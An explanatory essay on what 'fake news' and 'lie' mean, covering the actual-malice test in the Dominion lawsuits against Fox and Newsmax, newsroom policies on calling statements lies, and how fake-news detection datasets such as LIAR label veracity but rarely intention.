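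In both cases, the relevant state of mind is that of the person who decided to publish. The same approach works for the Pope story if we separately judge the decisions made by the fantasy site, Ending the Fed and each person who shared the link. A single label on the text would leave out most of those decisions.

### Should people stop saying "fake news"?

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that academics and journalists should stop using the phrase "fake news". He argues that it has no stable public meaning, so people who use it may be talking about different things. He also considers it unnecessary, because English already has words such as "lie", "bullshit" and "misleading". His third objection is that politicians use it as propaganda against the press, and scholars who adopt it make that use look respectable. Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, says that the term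 itself is a new and growing problem.

The phrase "fake news" is used as propaganda, as when Trump used it against critical coverage. The philosopher Matthew Dentith even takes "fake news" to name an accusation, not the stories accused. Gelfert replies that this gets the order backwards, because people were inventing news stories before politicians started using the phrase to attack coverage.

Jaster and Lanius compare "fake news" with "racist" and "cheating". People use these words to condemn, and sometimes misuse them as mere abuse, but the words also describe something, so others can check whether an accusation is correct. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people broadly agree about what cheating at cards involves, whereas five careful definitions of fake news differ on whether it includes a sincere website or a doctored inspection report.

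Fallis and Mathiesen reply to Habgood-Coote that their definition fits people's judgements about cases and explains why fake news is dangerous. On their account, counterfeits mislead readers and can also make them lose faith in real journalism. This is a good reason to have a term for sham journalism, but "counterfeit news" could be that term, without the political history of "fake news".

Habgood-Coote's point about existing words is especially persuasive for researchers who label articles. "False, by a writer who didn't care, on a site made to look like a newspaper" is longer than "fake", but another researcher can check each part of it. A new name without such detail may be just as confusing. In 2017 Facebook replaced "fake news" with "false news", which it defined as intentionally false information designed to be confused with legitimate news. Anyone who saw only the new name would reasonably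 have thought it included honest mistakes.

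## How can anyone show that a publisher did not believe its story?

Anyone who calls a published story a lie has to show what the people behind it believed. The inspector's more or less public file can settle whether the Harwick water plant failed its inspection. Showing whether the reporter believed her story usually takes private evidence, such as a message she sent to a friend before she wrote it.

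### What counts as evidence of disbelief

Evidence of disbelief is strong if it is much more common among publishers who disbelieve their stories than among those who believe them. Suppose that 400 publishers each run a false story, and that 100 of them disbelieve their story while 300 believe it. Before publication, 30 of the disbelievers and three of the believers, perhaps as a joke, send a private message calling the story false. An investigator who finds such a message can be about 91 per cent sure that the publisher disbelieved the story, since 30 of the 33 publishers who sent one did.

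Suppose that 90 of the 100 publishers who disbelieved their stories stood to make money from them, and so did 240 of the 300 who believed theirs. Finding a financial motive then raises the chance of disbelief only from 25 to 27 per cent. Finding no message expressing disbelief lowers it only to 19 per cent, because most people who disbelieve a story never write that down.

The table gives a rough ranking of the main kinds of evidence.

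| Evidence | How else could it arise? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | The question was vague, or the person gained something by confessing. | Very strong if it concerns the particular claim |
| Private messages | The writer was joking, wrote after publication or had no say over the story. | Strong if the person, the claim and the date all fit |
| Fabricated sources | The reporter believed the story but had no support for it. | Strong about the source, weaker about the story |
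| Repetition after correction | The publisher distrusted whoever made the correction. | Moderate, and stronger if the correction came with proof |
| Implausibility | The publisher was gullible. | Weak to moderate |
| Motive | Honest publishers want money and readers too. | Weak alone |

Few publishers confess as Jayson Blair did. A fabricated source is weaker evidence than a confession. A reporter who invents a witness to the failed inspection is untruthful about the witness, but she may still believe that the plant failed, and if so, her claim about the plant is truthful.

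Whether repeating a corrected story shows that the publisher did not believe it depends on who made the correction. If the inspector sends the newspaper her file and the editor prints the claim again, it is hard to see how he could still believe it. But if the correction comes from the mayor, the editor may think the mayor is lying.

### The "actual malice" test

Since the U.S. Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, American courts have often had to decide what a publisher believed. An Alabama official had sued the newspaper over a paid advertisement. The court ruled that public officials can't win damages for a defamatory statement about their official conduct just by showing that it is false. They must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for whether it was. The same test now applies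 to public figures.

The term "actual malice" is confusing because Justice William Brennan did not use it in its usual sense of a malicious purpose, as the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, points out. A reporter who makes up a story about the mayor has acted with actual malice even if she bears him no grudge. If she believes the story, she has not, even if she hates him.

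Knowledge of falsity is close to the second condition in the traditional definition of lying, since anyone who knows that a statement is false also believes that it is. But the test requires the statement to be false, so the reporter who makes up a story about a failed inspection can't lose a defamation case over her lie if that failed inspection really happened. The test also doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a broadcaster who airs a claim he knows is false meets it even if he only wants to stop viewers changing channels.

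Courts define reckless disregard by the publisher's doubts, although the term sounds like it means bullshit, or indifference to the truth. In a 2023 opinion, the Delaware Superior Court explained that a publisher is reckless if it "entertained serious doubts" about a statement or was highly aware that it was probably false. A reporter who gives her story a 40 per cent chance of being true would probably be reckless. A content farm owner who never considered whether his story was true might not be, because he would have had no doubts about it.

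Failing to investigate is not enough by itself to show that a publisher did not believe its story, even if a careful person would have checked. But courts don't let publishers deliberately avoid the truth and then plead ignorance, and a jury may infer recklessness if a story was so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it.

The law also holds everyone who takes part in publishing a defamatory statement responsible for it, so a producer who knows that a guest's claim is false can be at fault even if the guest sincerely believes it. The producer hasn't lied on the traditional definition, because he hasn't stated anything. But the plaintiff has to prove that someone responsible for publishing the statement knew it was false or doubted it, and another employee's doubts don't count. Because the proof must be "clear and convincing", a publisher that disbelieved its story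 can still win the case.

Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result in 1964 but thought the test protected the press too little. In his opinion, as reproduced by the National Constitution Center, he wrote that requiring proof of malice gives "at best an evanescent protection" to people who criticise public affairs.

### *Dominion v. Fox News*

Twenty-eight American states used voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems in the 2020 presidential election. After Joe Biden won, supporters of Donald Trump, including the lawyers Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani, alleged on Fox programmes that the election had been stolen. Fox broadcast claims that Dominion had rigged the vote, that its software had switched votes, that it belonged to a company founded in Venezuela to rig elections for Hugo Chávez, and that it had paid kickbacks to officials. Dominion sued Fox News in March 2021 over twenty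 statements.

The judge, Eric Davis, ruled on 31 March 2023 that it was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the statements about Dominion was true. Dominion had relied on audits, recounts, testimony and some of Fox's own admissions. Fox argued that it had truthfully reported what the president was alleging. Davis replied that what mattered was whether the allegations were true, not whether Fox had repeated them accurately. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he would tell the jurors that the statements were false, so they would not have to consider the matter themselves.

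Most of the evidence about what Fox believed came from inside the company. In *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), the Delaware Superior Court describes a fact-check that Fox's research department, the Brainroom, completed on 13 November 2020. The Brainroom called claims that Dominion had switched or deleted votes "100% false". Dominion also sent Fox reporters and producers more than 3,600 emails rebutting the allegations.

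Some of Fox's best-known presenters were scornful in private. On 19 November the host Tucker Carlson texted a colleague, "Sidney Powell is lying by the way. I caught her." Sean Hannity, another host, testified that he "did not believe it for one second", but added that he had waited for proof. According to the Delaware Superior Court, Dominion also cited an email that Powell had sent the host Maria Bartiromo before an interview. Its anonymous author claimed that Dominion machines flipped votes, that she had visions, and that she had been "internally decapitated".

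Dominion argued that Fox also had a financial motive. Fox had angered many viewers by being the first network to call Arizona for Biden. By 15 November its daytime audience had fallen by 34 per cent, while that of Newsmax, a smaller conservative rival, had risen from 57,000 to 329,000. The host Lou Dobbs called any day with Powell or Giuliani "guaranteed gold". Fox replied that ratings did not drive its revenue.

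These messages leave little doubt that many people at Fox disbelieved the story, but they are weaker evidence about the people responsible for each broadcast. Bartiromo texted on 20 November, "This was fraud. No one can tell me differently." Dobbs testified that he still believed the election was stolen. If they were sincere, they are like the man who runs a website about poisonings he is convinced took place, and the case over their programmes would depend on what their producers and executives thought.

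Carlson's messages raise a different difficulty because the challenged statement on his programme came from a guest, the pillow manufacturer Mike Lindell. Carlson testified that he had expected Lindell to talk about his suspension from Twitter and didn't know he would bring up Dominion. But notes prepared before the show mentioned Lindell's "new evidence" about voting machines, which makes this account harder to accept.

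Fox generally answered the messages by saying that its staff had been waiting for evidence, which they thought might appear before states finished verifying the results in mid-December. Someone waiting for evidence may not have decided what to believe. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, fits this description when he responds to an article about election fraud with "but where's the evidence?" Carlson fits it much less well, because he said that Powell was lying.

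Davis refused to rule for either side on actual malice. A judge can decide an issue before trial only if no reasonable jury could disagree, and he found that a reasonable jury could accept either account.

Fox settled in April 2023 for $787.5 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so no jury decided whether anyone responsible for the statements knew they were false or seriously doubted them, or whether the parent company had taken part in publishing them. The size of the payment doesn't resolve either question, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because it fears weeks of testimony about its executives' emails.

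Showing that the story was false took different evidence from showing that its publisher did not believe it. By late November 2020, anyone could read online that fifty-nine experts had found no credible evidence of computer fraud, and that a hand recount in Georgia had confirmed the result there. Outsiders learned what Carlson had texted only because a lawsuit forced Fox to hand over its messages. Most false stories never lead to a lawsuit, often because they don't defame anyone who could sue. A researcher who labels such a story from its text has to guess what its publisher knew.

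### Newsmax and the limits of a confession

Dominion sued Newsmax in August 2021 over nineteen statements from the six weeks after the election. On 9 April 2025, the same judge ruled that all nineteen were false and again left actual malice to a jury (Davis, 2025, *US Dominion, Inc. v. Newsmax Media, Inc*).

This time Dominion had something close to a confession from Christopher Ruddy, the founder and chief executive of Newsmax. He testified that he "never believed" the assertions about Dominion, according to the company's lawyers. Asked whether he had seriously doubted that a criminal conspiracy had used voting machines to rig the election, he said, "I had serious doubts is a fair answer." On 12 November 2020 he sent colleagues a memo saying that Newsmax had no evidence of widespread voter fraud. Later that month he told the owner of another news outlet that Powell was "nuts".

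Newsmax answered that Ruddy was talking about election conspiracy theories in general, not about any particular claim about Dominion. It also said he had not approved any of the statements. Davis thought reasonable jurors could disagree about whether Ruddy had admitted serious doubts about Dominion. That seems generous to Newsmax, since a person who doubts that anyone rigged the election with voting machines presumably doubts that Dominion did. Newsmax's second answer is better, because even a clear confession from a chief executive doesn't show what a host believed, or that the chief executive had any part in a particular broadcast.

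The parties also disputed whose beliefs counted as the company's. Newsmax argued that several of its hosts were independent contractors, so the law could not attribute their states of mind to the network. Dominion replied that Newsmax controlled the hosts' work, whatever their contracts called them. Davis left this question to the jury too.

The case also includes an unusually clear example of a publisher repeating a claim after correcting it. On 19 December Newsmax posted a notice on its website saying that nobody had offered evidence that Dominion had manipulated votes, and Newsmax says it broadcast the notice across its programmes on 21 December. That same day it interviewed Lindell on one of its shows, and the interview included one of the nineteen statements that Davis later found to be false. Newsmax couldn't easily dismiss the correction as self-serving, because Newsmax itself had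 issued it. But the notice is better evidence of what the managers who issued it believed than of what Lindell believed, since he may have thought everything he said was true.

On 7 November, after other networks had called the election for Biden, Newsmax's head of programming texted a producer, "We are not calling it. It is a huge opportunity for us." This motive explains why Newsmax might have aired claims its managers disbelieved. It doesn't show that they disbelieved them, because a network that sincerely thought the result was in doubt would have had the same opportunity.

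On 15 August 2025, two months before the trial was due to begin, Newsmax settled for $67 million. According to Good Morning America's *Dominion Voting Systems settles defamation lawsuit with Newsmax over 2020 election claims* (2025), $27 million was due that day and $20 million by 15 January 2026. NPR's *Newsmax pays $67 million to settle defamation case* (2025) gives January 2027 as the deadline for the rest. Axios' *Newsmax to pay $67M settlement to Dominion Voting Systems* (2025) reports that Newsmax had already paid $40 million in 2024 to settle a similar case brought by Smartmatic, another voting-machine company.

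Newsmax admitted nothing about its state of mind. Bloomberg Tax's *Newsmax to Pay $67 Million to Settle Dominion Voting Case* (2025) quotes the company as saying "we stand by our coverage" and reports that it denied defaming Dominion. As in the Fox case, a judge ruled that the statements were false and the company agreed to a large payment, but there was no finding about what anyone believed.

### When should journalists call a false statement a lie?

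Reporters face the same problem without the power to demand anyone's emails. In January 2017, President Trump repeated his claim that millions of people had voted illegally in the 2016 election. *The New York Times* called this a lie, as MPR News' *Journalists struggle with the ‘L word’* (2017) describes. NPR, the American public radio network, decided not to call it one.

Mary Louise Kelly, an NPR correspondent, explained the decision on air on 25 January. She quoted the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of a lie as "a false statement made with intent to deceive", and said she couldn't know Trump's intent without being able to "peer into" his head. She could report what he had said and whether it matched the facts. NPR's head of news, Michael Oreskes, had another reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *NPR won’t use ‘lie’ on Trump statements* (2017). He thought words like "lie"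 got in the way of establishing facts and sharing them with everyone, and he wanted people to understand that NPR's reports were not just its opinions.

Many listeners were furious about NPR's policy on the word "lie". They used words such as "cowardice" and "complicit", and far fewer wrote in to agree, according to an NPR column carried by the radio station WPSU (2017). According to the column, the policy is to "largely avoid" the word, which is less than a complete ban. The magazine publisher Time Inc. took the same view, as reported in its own magazine Fortune (2017).

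The journalist Sam Biddle objected that, by NPR's standard, nobody could ever call anyone but themselves a liar. Common Dreams (2017), a progressive news site that quotes him, added that people had debunked the claim dozens of times, including directly to Trump's press secretary. MPR News similarly noted that Trump had repeated the claim before and that people had told him it was false.

Biddle is right that Kelly's standard is too strict, since even courts don't require direct access to anyone's thoughts. A newsroom that had a politician's private admission could reasonably call his statement a lie. The evidence in January 2017 was weaker, because it consisted mainly of repetition after correction, and a stubborn believer would also repeat the claim.

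The Fox case later illustrated this difficulty. In December 2020 Paul Ryan, a member of the board of Fox's parent company and a former Republican Speaker of the House, texted the Murdochs about Trump's claims of a stolen election. He thought Trump had "actually convinced himself of this farce". Ryan may have been wrong, and he was writing about a different election. But if he was right, Trump was not lying about the 2020 election, however often others had corrected him.

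Reporters can avoid much of this argument by describing the evidence. For example, a reporter can write, "Trump repeated the claim after officials had told him it was false." The reporter can prove that, and readers can decide for themselves what Trump believed. If the reporter later obtains a message in which Trump admits he made the claim up, the reporter can then call it a lie.

News organisations still differ in how they describe such claims. In August 2025 Axios wrote in its own voice that Newsmax had aired "2020 election lies". The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a report that used "lies" to describe what the lawsuit alleged, while NPR wrote of "false conspiracy theories" and "other falsehoods". NPR went no further than Davis's findings. Axios may have meant that whoever invented the claims was lying, but readers could easily and wrongly conclude that a court had found Newsmax to be lying.

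## What do the true and false labels in research datasets record?

Many of the labels in false-news datasets began as fact-checkers' verdicts. In the 2015 speech announcing his run for president, Donald Trump said that America's gross domestic product had been "below zero" in the last quarter and that it was "never below zero". PolitiFact found from official figures that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, and gave the claim its lowest grade, "Pants on Fire". Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, included the claim, labeled "pants-fire", in LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements for training programs to detect fake news. A researcher who wants only two labels would label it "fake".

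By this point several people have made decisions about the claim, but none of them has had to decide whether Trump believed it.

### How PolitiFact chooses and grades a claim

According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), PolitiFact's journalists look for significant claims by politicians that they can verify, that others are likely to repeat, and that would make a typical person wonder, "Is that true?" They don't check opinions, and they avoid claims that are obviously slips of the tongue, so some of the clearest honest mistakes never get a grade.

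According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a later account of its methods, its journalists more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. That is sensible for a news organisation, but it makes the proportion of false statements in a dataset a poor guide to how often politicians say false things.

A writer researches the claim and recommends a grade, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The table gives Adair's published definitions and Wang's labels for the same grades.

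| PolitiFact's grade | PolitiFact's definition | Label in LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| True | "accurate and there's nothing significant missing" | true |
| Mostly True | "accurate but needs clarification or additional information" | mostly-true |
| Half True | "partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context" | half-true |
| Mostly False | has "an element of truth" but ignores "critical facts that would give a different impression" | barely-true |
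| False | "not accurate" | false |
| Pants on Fire | "not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim" | pants-fire |

None of the definitions refers to what the speaker believed or intended. The middle grades do cover omissions, so they apply to some statements that are misleading but not false. The report that the Harwick water plant failed its inspection left out that the only fault was a late form. If PolitiFact checked that report, it might well choose Half True or Mostly False, but the grade would be the same whether the reporter left out the late form to frighten readers or didn't know about it.

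The editors also consider "the point the person was trying to make". This helps them work out what a statement means, but it doesn't show whether the person believes that point.

Other PolitiFact rules affect what a low grade means. The speaker bears the burden of proof, so a low grade may partly reflect a failure to produce evidence. PolitiFact also judges a statement by the information available when the person made it. If a statement contains several claims, the editors look at each one and then grade the whole statement.

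Choosing between neighbouring grades is partly a matter of judgement. PolitiFact's founding editor accepts in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complicated fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but he defends the grades because journalists research and document each one. *Mind the Gap* (Bodrunova, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Lim, which found that fact-checkers agreed well about obvious truths and falsehoods but less well about "half true" and "mostly false" claims. These two grades are therefore the least reliable, although they come closest to recording whether a claim is misleading.

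### "Pants on Fire" without a liar

PolitiFact's lowest grade, Pants on Fire, is named after the playground taunt "Liar, liar, pants on fire", but a claim can get this grade without anyone having lied. One of Wang's examples is a story that newly elected Republican senators had signed a pledge to eliminate the food stamp programme. More than 115,000 social media users shared it. PolitiFact traced the story to a website that inconspicuously described itself as satire, and concluded that the users had believed it because they hadn't checked. It still rated the claim Pants on Fire. LIAR lists the speaker as "Facebook posts" and gives the claim the same label as Trump's claim about the economy.

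PolitiFact takes care not to treat its grades as accusations of lying. In *Why PolitiFact doesn't use the word 'lie'*, Holan (2018) gives much the same reason as NPR for avoiding the word. PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, Katie Sanders, writes in a Poynter column (2025) that "lie" implies "a degree of intent that we don't have the capacity to prove". The policy was still in force in June 2026, according to Jacobson's *What we learned from investigating presidential falsehoods* (2026).

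PolitiFact makes one exception, its annual "Lie of the Year". Sanders says the winning claim must be often repeated, demonstrably false and consequential. A claim could meet all three conditions even if the person who made it believed it.

Wang's paper is less cautious. It presents fake news detection as a problem in "deception detection", and the dataset's name suggests that its false statements are lies, although the fact-checkers who supplied the verdicts had declined to call them that.

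### What happens when researchers merge grades

LIAR also contains some labels that were never about truth. Besides its main scale, PolitiFact has a "Flip-O-Meter", which rates whether politicians have changed their position on an issue as No Flip, Half Flip or Full Flop. Wang treated these ratings as duplicates of other labels and converted them to "true", "half-true" and "false". LIAR could therefore label a senator's statement about a tax "false" because she had honestly changed her mind, or "true" because she had kept the same position, however bad her argument for it. Wang doesn't report how many statements this affected.

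PolitiFact changed its grades during the period LIAR covers, mainly 2007 to 2016. "Barely-true" is the old name for Mostly False, and its definition stayed the same. The meaning of Half True changed more. In 2007 Adair described a Half True statement as "accurate" but lacking important details or context, whereas by 2013 it was only "partially accurate", so two statements labelled "half-true" may have met different standards.

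Wang checked PolitiFact's verdicts by reading a random sample of 200 of its reports and recording whether the research team agreed. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82. But it is much easier to agree with a verdict after reading the argument for it than to reach the same verdict independently. The figure shows that the reports were persuasive, though it is weak evidence that another fact-checker would have chosen the same grade.

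A further problem with reducing the six grades to two is that "half-true" must be counted as either real or fake. Each label in LIAR has between 2,063 and 2,638 statements, except "pants-fire", which has 1,050. Moving "half-true" from "real" to "fake" would therefore relabel between 16 and 21 per cent of the dataset without any change in the statements themselves. It would also put a politician who left out some context in the same category as one who made up the whole story.

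A program trained on LIAR usually gets only the statement, which averages about 18 words. In Wang's tests, the best program that used only the text chose the right one of the six labels 27 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for always choosing the most common label. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) gives 34.5 per cent as the best result it found from earlier programs working under the same conditions. These low scores are unsurprising, because the wording of Trump's claim, for example, doesn't show how often the American economy has shrunk. A program needs information about the economic history or some way to look it up.

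### Whole texts in the PolitiFact-Oslo Corpus

*The PolitiFact-Oslo Corpus* (Põldvere, Uddin and Thomas, 2023) also uses PolitiFact's verdicts, but includes the complete posts and articles in which the claims appeared. This is better for studying news, since a statement of 18 words may omit the context that made it misleading. Each text has its own verdict and is labelled with its source and text type.

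The corpus has 2,745 texts, of which 2,272 are false and 473 are true, because fact-checkers prefer debunking false claims to confirming true ones. A program that labelled every text false would be right 83 per cent of the time. When Põldvere and colleagues tested several programs on the two-label version, one of them, XLNet, scored 98.6 per cent on false texts but 28.6 per cent on true ones, which means it labelled most of the true texts false.

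The share of true texts also varies by type. Of the 52 press releases, 25 are true, compared with 42 of the 393 news and blog texts. A program could therefore improve its score a little by learning to recognise press releases. The corpus records each text's type, so researchers can guard against this by comparing true and false texts of the same type, but that leaves a program only 42 true news and blog texts to learn from.

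The corpus's makers later described two main limitations. The first was that it had too few true texts. They decided to add some from other fact-checkers, but one organisation's "Mostly True" may be another's "Half True". The second was that copyright and privacy rules prevented them from releasing the corpus publicly, though they were considering an online service that would show short extracts. Without access to the texts, other researchers can't easily check how well the verdicts fit them.

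### When an article inherits its outlet's label

Checking articles one at a time is slow, so some researchers label whole outlets. They take a list of websites that someone considers unreliable, download thousands of articles from them and label every article "fake". They also download articles from established newspapers and label those "real". This method would give the label "real" to the stories Jayson Blair fabricated for *The New York Times*.

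The website lists often mix different faults. BS Detector, a browser add-on that warned people about links to listed websites, had ten categories. Bodrunova reports that they included fake news, satire, extreme bias, state news, hate groups and clickbait. A state broadcaster's accurate weather report would get the same label as its propaganda.

Other datasets label only one side by source. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* describes a collection of about 10,500 social media posts on COVID-19. The "fake" posts came from fact-checking websites, and the "real" ones came from verified Twitter accounts. In 2020, verification indicated that an account belonged to the person or organisation it named. The "real" label therefore records who posted, so an official's honest mistake about masks could have been labelled "real".

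Labels like these can make a detection program look better than it is. Grieve and Woodfield point out that blogs are more informal than newspapers, whether or not they are accurate. Fringe sites and newspapers also tend to cover different topics, and their writers may differ in education and training. If all the "fake" articles come from fringe sites and all the "real" ones from newspapers, a program can score well by using these differences to tell the two types of outlet apart, which most readers can already do.

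A dataset from BuzzFeed News gives an idea of the size of the problem. Journalists checked articles from mainstream outlets and from extremist left-wing and right-wing websites. Grieve and Woodfield report that over 90 per cent of the mainstream material was rated true, compared with around 50 per cent of the material from extremist sites. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 articles from each group, of which 900 mainstream articles and 500 extremist ones are true, and treats the rest as false. (This is a simplification, because BuzzFeed also had grades for mixed articles and for those with no factual content.)

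If the researcher labels the articles by outlet, 100 false articles from mainstream outlets will be marked "real" and 500 true articles from extremist sites will be marked "fake". A program that had learned only to tell the two kinds of site apart could match every label and still misjudge the truth of 600 of the 2,000 articles.

Checking each article, as BuzzFeed did, corrects the labels, but it is still tempting to judge articles by their outlet. Extremist sites published 500 of the 600 false articles, so a program that flagged everything from those sites would catch 83 per cent of them. It would also flag 500 true ones and miss every false article in the mainstream press, where readers are probably least prepared for one.

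LIAR has a similar weakness, although its labels apply to individual statements. It mixes statements from campaign speeches, news releases, television interviews and Facebook posts. Grieve and Woodfield note that Wang does not say whether true and false statements are balanced across these sources.

### Do any datasets label intention?

In *Annotation-Scheme Reconstruction for "Fake News" and Japanese Fake News Dataset*, Murayama, Hisada and colleagues (2022) examined 51 datasets for detecting fake news. Of these, 33 had only two labels, "fake" and "real", which are easier to use in machine learning. The others had finer scales that varied by fact-checker. Snopes, for example, mainly uses five grades, including "Mixture", which PolitiFact doesn't have.

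None of the 51 datasets had labels for intention, yet many studies in the field define fake news as intentionally false, often in the words of Allcott and Gentzkow. Murayama and colleagues therefore suggest calling most programs trained on these datasets "false information detection models". That is a much better name, although even "false" is too strong for a program trained on labels given to whole outlets.

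*Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (Murayama, 2021), a broader survey of 118 datasets, gives much the same practical reason for this as Zhou and Zafarani: intention is difficult to judge.

That was true in 2022 but no longer is. Murayama and colleagues themselves published a Japanese dataset whose annotators judge whether the person spreading a story knew it was false, and the *MALicious INTent Dataset* of 2026 has labels for malicious intent. But the PolitiFact-Oslo Corpus, which appeared after the survey, still uses veracity labels throughout.

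Bodrunova, writing in 2026, still finds it surprisingly rare for researchers to distinguish misinformation from disinformation in their studies. She bases this on 45 papers that discussed concepts or classification, not on a count of datasets. She began with 746 papers and set most of them aside because they described individual attempts at detection. Intention labels are probably uncommon, but some now exist, so the figure of none out of 51 does not describe the field today.

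### Why researchers keep using veracity labels

Anyone who doubts PolitiFact's verdict on Trump's claim can look up the growth figures. PolitiFact publishes its sources with every verdict, and if it discovers a significant mistake, its editors meet again and can change the verdict. A label marking the claim as one Trump didn't believe would rarely have a public record like this to support it.

Published verdicts also let different teams test their programs on the same labels, so a better score is more likely to mean a better program, and there are many verdicts to use. Before LIAR, one of the first public datasets of fact-checked claims had 221 statements and another had 300 rumours, too few to train the kind of program Wang wanted. Ten years of PolitiFact's work gave LIAR more than 12,000 labelled statements.

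Some researchers have studied deception by recruiting people online to write fake reviews and comparing them with apparently truthful reviews from TripAdvisor. They know the fake reviews are deceptive because they asked for them. But Wang objects that programs trained on these reviews may do badly on real-world reviews, since the recruits wrote in an artificial setting. The fake and truthful reviews also come from different places, so a program might learn to distinguish recruits' writing from tourists' writing instead of learning to detect deception.

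Labels can also come from the public. For the CREDBANK dataset, researchers collected 60 million tweets about 1,049 events and gathered 30 ratings of each event's truth on a five-point scale. Bodrunova objects that such ratings record what people commonly think is true, so a popular rumour could get a high score.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are often the best labels available for a team that wants to find false claims, but their advantages depend on the dataset keeping the original information. A reader can compare a "Half True" rating with PolitiFact's definition and read the article behind the rating. If the dataset contains only the word "fake", the reader can't tell whether it refers to an invented story, a missing detail or the reputation of a website.

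### Would more shades of truth help?

Bodrunova thinks the underlying problem is a gap between two ways of studying false news. Media scholars tend to see a "blurred border" between falsehood and interpretation, and they worry that attempts to remove false news will also remove legitimate opinion. Their categories are careful, but they agree on few signs in the text that would identify each one. Computational researchers mostly want a yes-or-no answer, and although they are good at finding such signs, they often use crude categories.

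She suggests that programs could sort news into more classes, such as true hard news, balanced interpretation, unbalanced interpretation and fake news. This would help with slanted articles whose facts are all correct, which don't fit well under either "true" or "false".

But adding more grades of truth doesn't show whether the speaker believed the claim. PolitiFact already has six grades, and the lowest includes claims by Facebook users who believed a satirical story about food stamps. Bodrunova recognises that intention is a separate matter and considers it the hardest feature of a news text to judge, because readers partly supply it themselves. She says that proving malicious intent behind a single article may usually be beyond academic research.

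Bodrunova's most persuasive argument is that researchers may accept a program that makes mistakes about 20 per cent of a large dataset, but the public would not accept the same chance of error for one important article. She thinks every news item deserves a presumption of innocence. The Harwick reporter whose clerk misread the inspection results would need that presumption even if the program made no mistakes about the facts, because it would correctly classify her story as false and then label it "fake".

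## How do annotators label intention, and do they agree?

The Japanese dataset that Murayama and colleagues published in 2022 records whether the person spreading a false story knew it was false, which none of the 51 earlier datasets in their survey did. Its annotators agreed closely on this, and for most stories they judged that the spreader did not know. The high agreement is surprising because the annotators had only public material, and knowledge is hard to establish even with a publisher's private messages.

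### The Japanese questions

The dataset covers 307 stories that spread on Twitter and that Fact Check Initiative Japan featured between July 2019 and October 2021. For each story, the researchers searched by hand for the post or article that started it. Four annotators tried the questions on 20 examples, discussed their disagreements and helped refine the guidelines. Three annotators then answered the questions for every story after reading the fact-check and the original posts and articles.

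One story was a video of a party debate, posted by a social media influencer. The fact-checkers said it left out parts of the debate, which made the opposition leader look bad. Another story gave advice on eating oysters without getting food poisoning, which the fact-checkers said would not reduce the risk. The annotators had to decide whether the people who posted such stories knew the stories were wrong.

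| Question | Answers, with the number of stories |
|---|---|
| How did the fact-checkers rate the story? | False (153), misleading (52), inaccurate (50), evidence unknown (30), pants on fire (16), half-true (4), true (1), no judgement yet (1) |
| Does the person spreading it know that it is false? | Definitely (20), probably (19), probably not (155), definitely not (107) |
| If so, how did someone create it? | Fabricated content (15), manipulated image (12), manipulated text (6), genuine content in a false context (6) |
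| If not, what went wrong? | Trusting another source (61), inadequate understanding (131), misleading presentation (70) |
| Who or what is the target? | Annotators copy out the names |
| Does the story flatter or denigrate the target? | Flatter (25), denigrate (181), neither (95) |
| What is its purpose? | Satire or parody (6), partisan (70), propaganda (67), none or unknown (158) |
| How harmful is it, from 0 to 5? | Average of 2 or less (145), more than 2 (156) |
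| What is the main kind of harm? | To reputations and trust (109), to understanding of politics and events (63), prejudice (42), confusion and anxiety (41), to health (29), conspiracy theory (11), harmless (6) |

Kappa was above 0.8 for the question about knowledge. Murayama and colleagues don't say whether they counted "definitely" and "probably" as different answers, but agreement was high either way. If they counted only "yes" and "no", any two annotators answering at random in the final proportions would have agreed about 77 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.8 would mean that they agreed on about 95 per cent of the stories. If they counted "definitely" and "probably" separately, it would mean about 88 per cent.

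For the two questions about how a story arose, kappa was only about 0.5. This is odd, since it seems easier to tell that someone has altered a picture than to tell what a stranger knew. Overlapping answers may partly explain this. For example, a person who repeats a mistranslated article has both trusted another source and failed to understand the news.

The answer "misleading presentation" causes a bigger problem. Murayama and colleagues use it for people who may understand the news well enough but convey it badly. That could describe a careless writer, but also the Harwick reporter, who knew about the late form and left it out to frighten her readers. The dataset classes all 70 of these stories as misinformation, which it defines as unintentional, so some of them may be deliberate deception.

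### How often did "false" mean "knowingly false"?

The annotators thought that the person spreading the story definitely or probably knew it was false in 39 of 301 cases. If they were right, someone who assumed that all 301 stories were knowingly false would have been correct about 13 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence that a fact-checker's verdict is a poor test of dishonesty.

The figure is less exact than it looks, because the 301 stories include 52 rated "misleading" and 30 whose evidence was unknown. The fact-checkers rated only 169 "false" or "pants on fire". Even if all 39 knowingly spread stories were among those 169, the share would rise only to 23 per cent.

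The annotators' uncertainty matters more. They chose a "probably" answer for 174 stories, more than half. If only the "definitely" answers are reliable, at least 20 people knew that their story was false and at least 107 did not, so the share who knew could be anywhere from 7 to 64 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is the annotators' best guess within that range.

It also applies only to stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Murayama and colleagues point out that this selection is biased and leaves out most fake news in Japan. A sample from hoax sites would probably contain a much larger share of knowing falsehoods.

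Some of the 39 stories may not have been meant to deceive anyone. In the dataset, a story counts as disinformation if the person spreading it knew it was false, but Murayama and colleagues acknowledge that such a story could be satire. The annotators gave six stories the purpose "satire or parody". If all six were among the 39, knowing falsehoods that weren't satire would make up 11 per cent of all the stories.

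The opposite error, deception that a fact-check misses, can't be calculated from this dataset.

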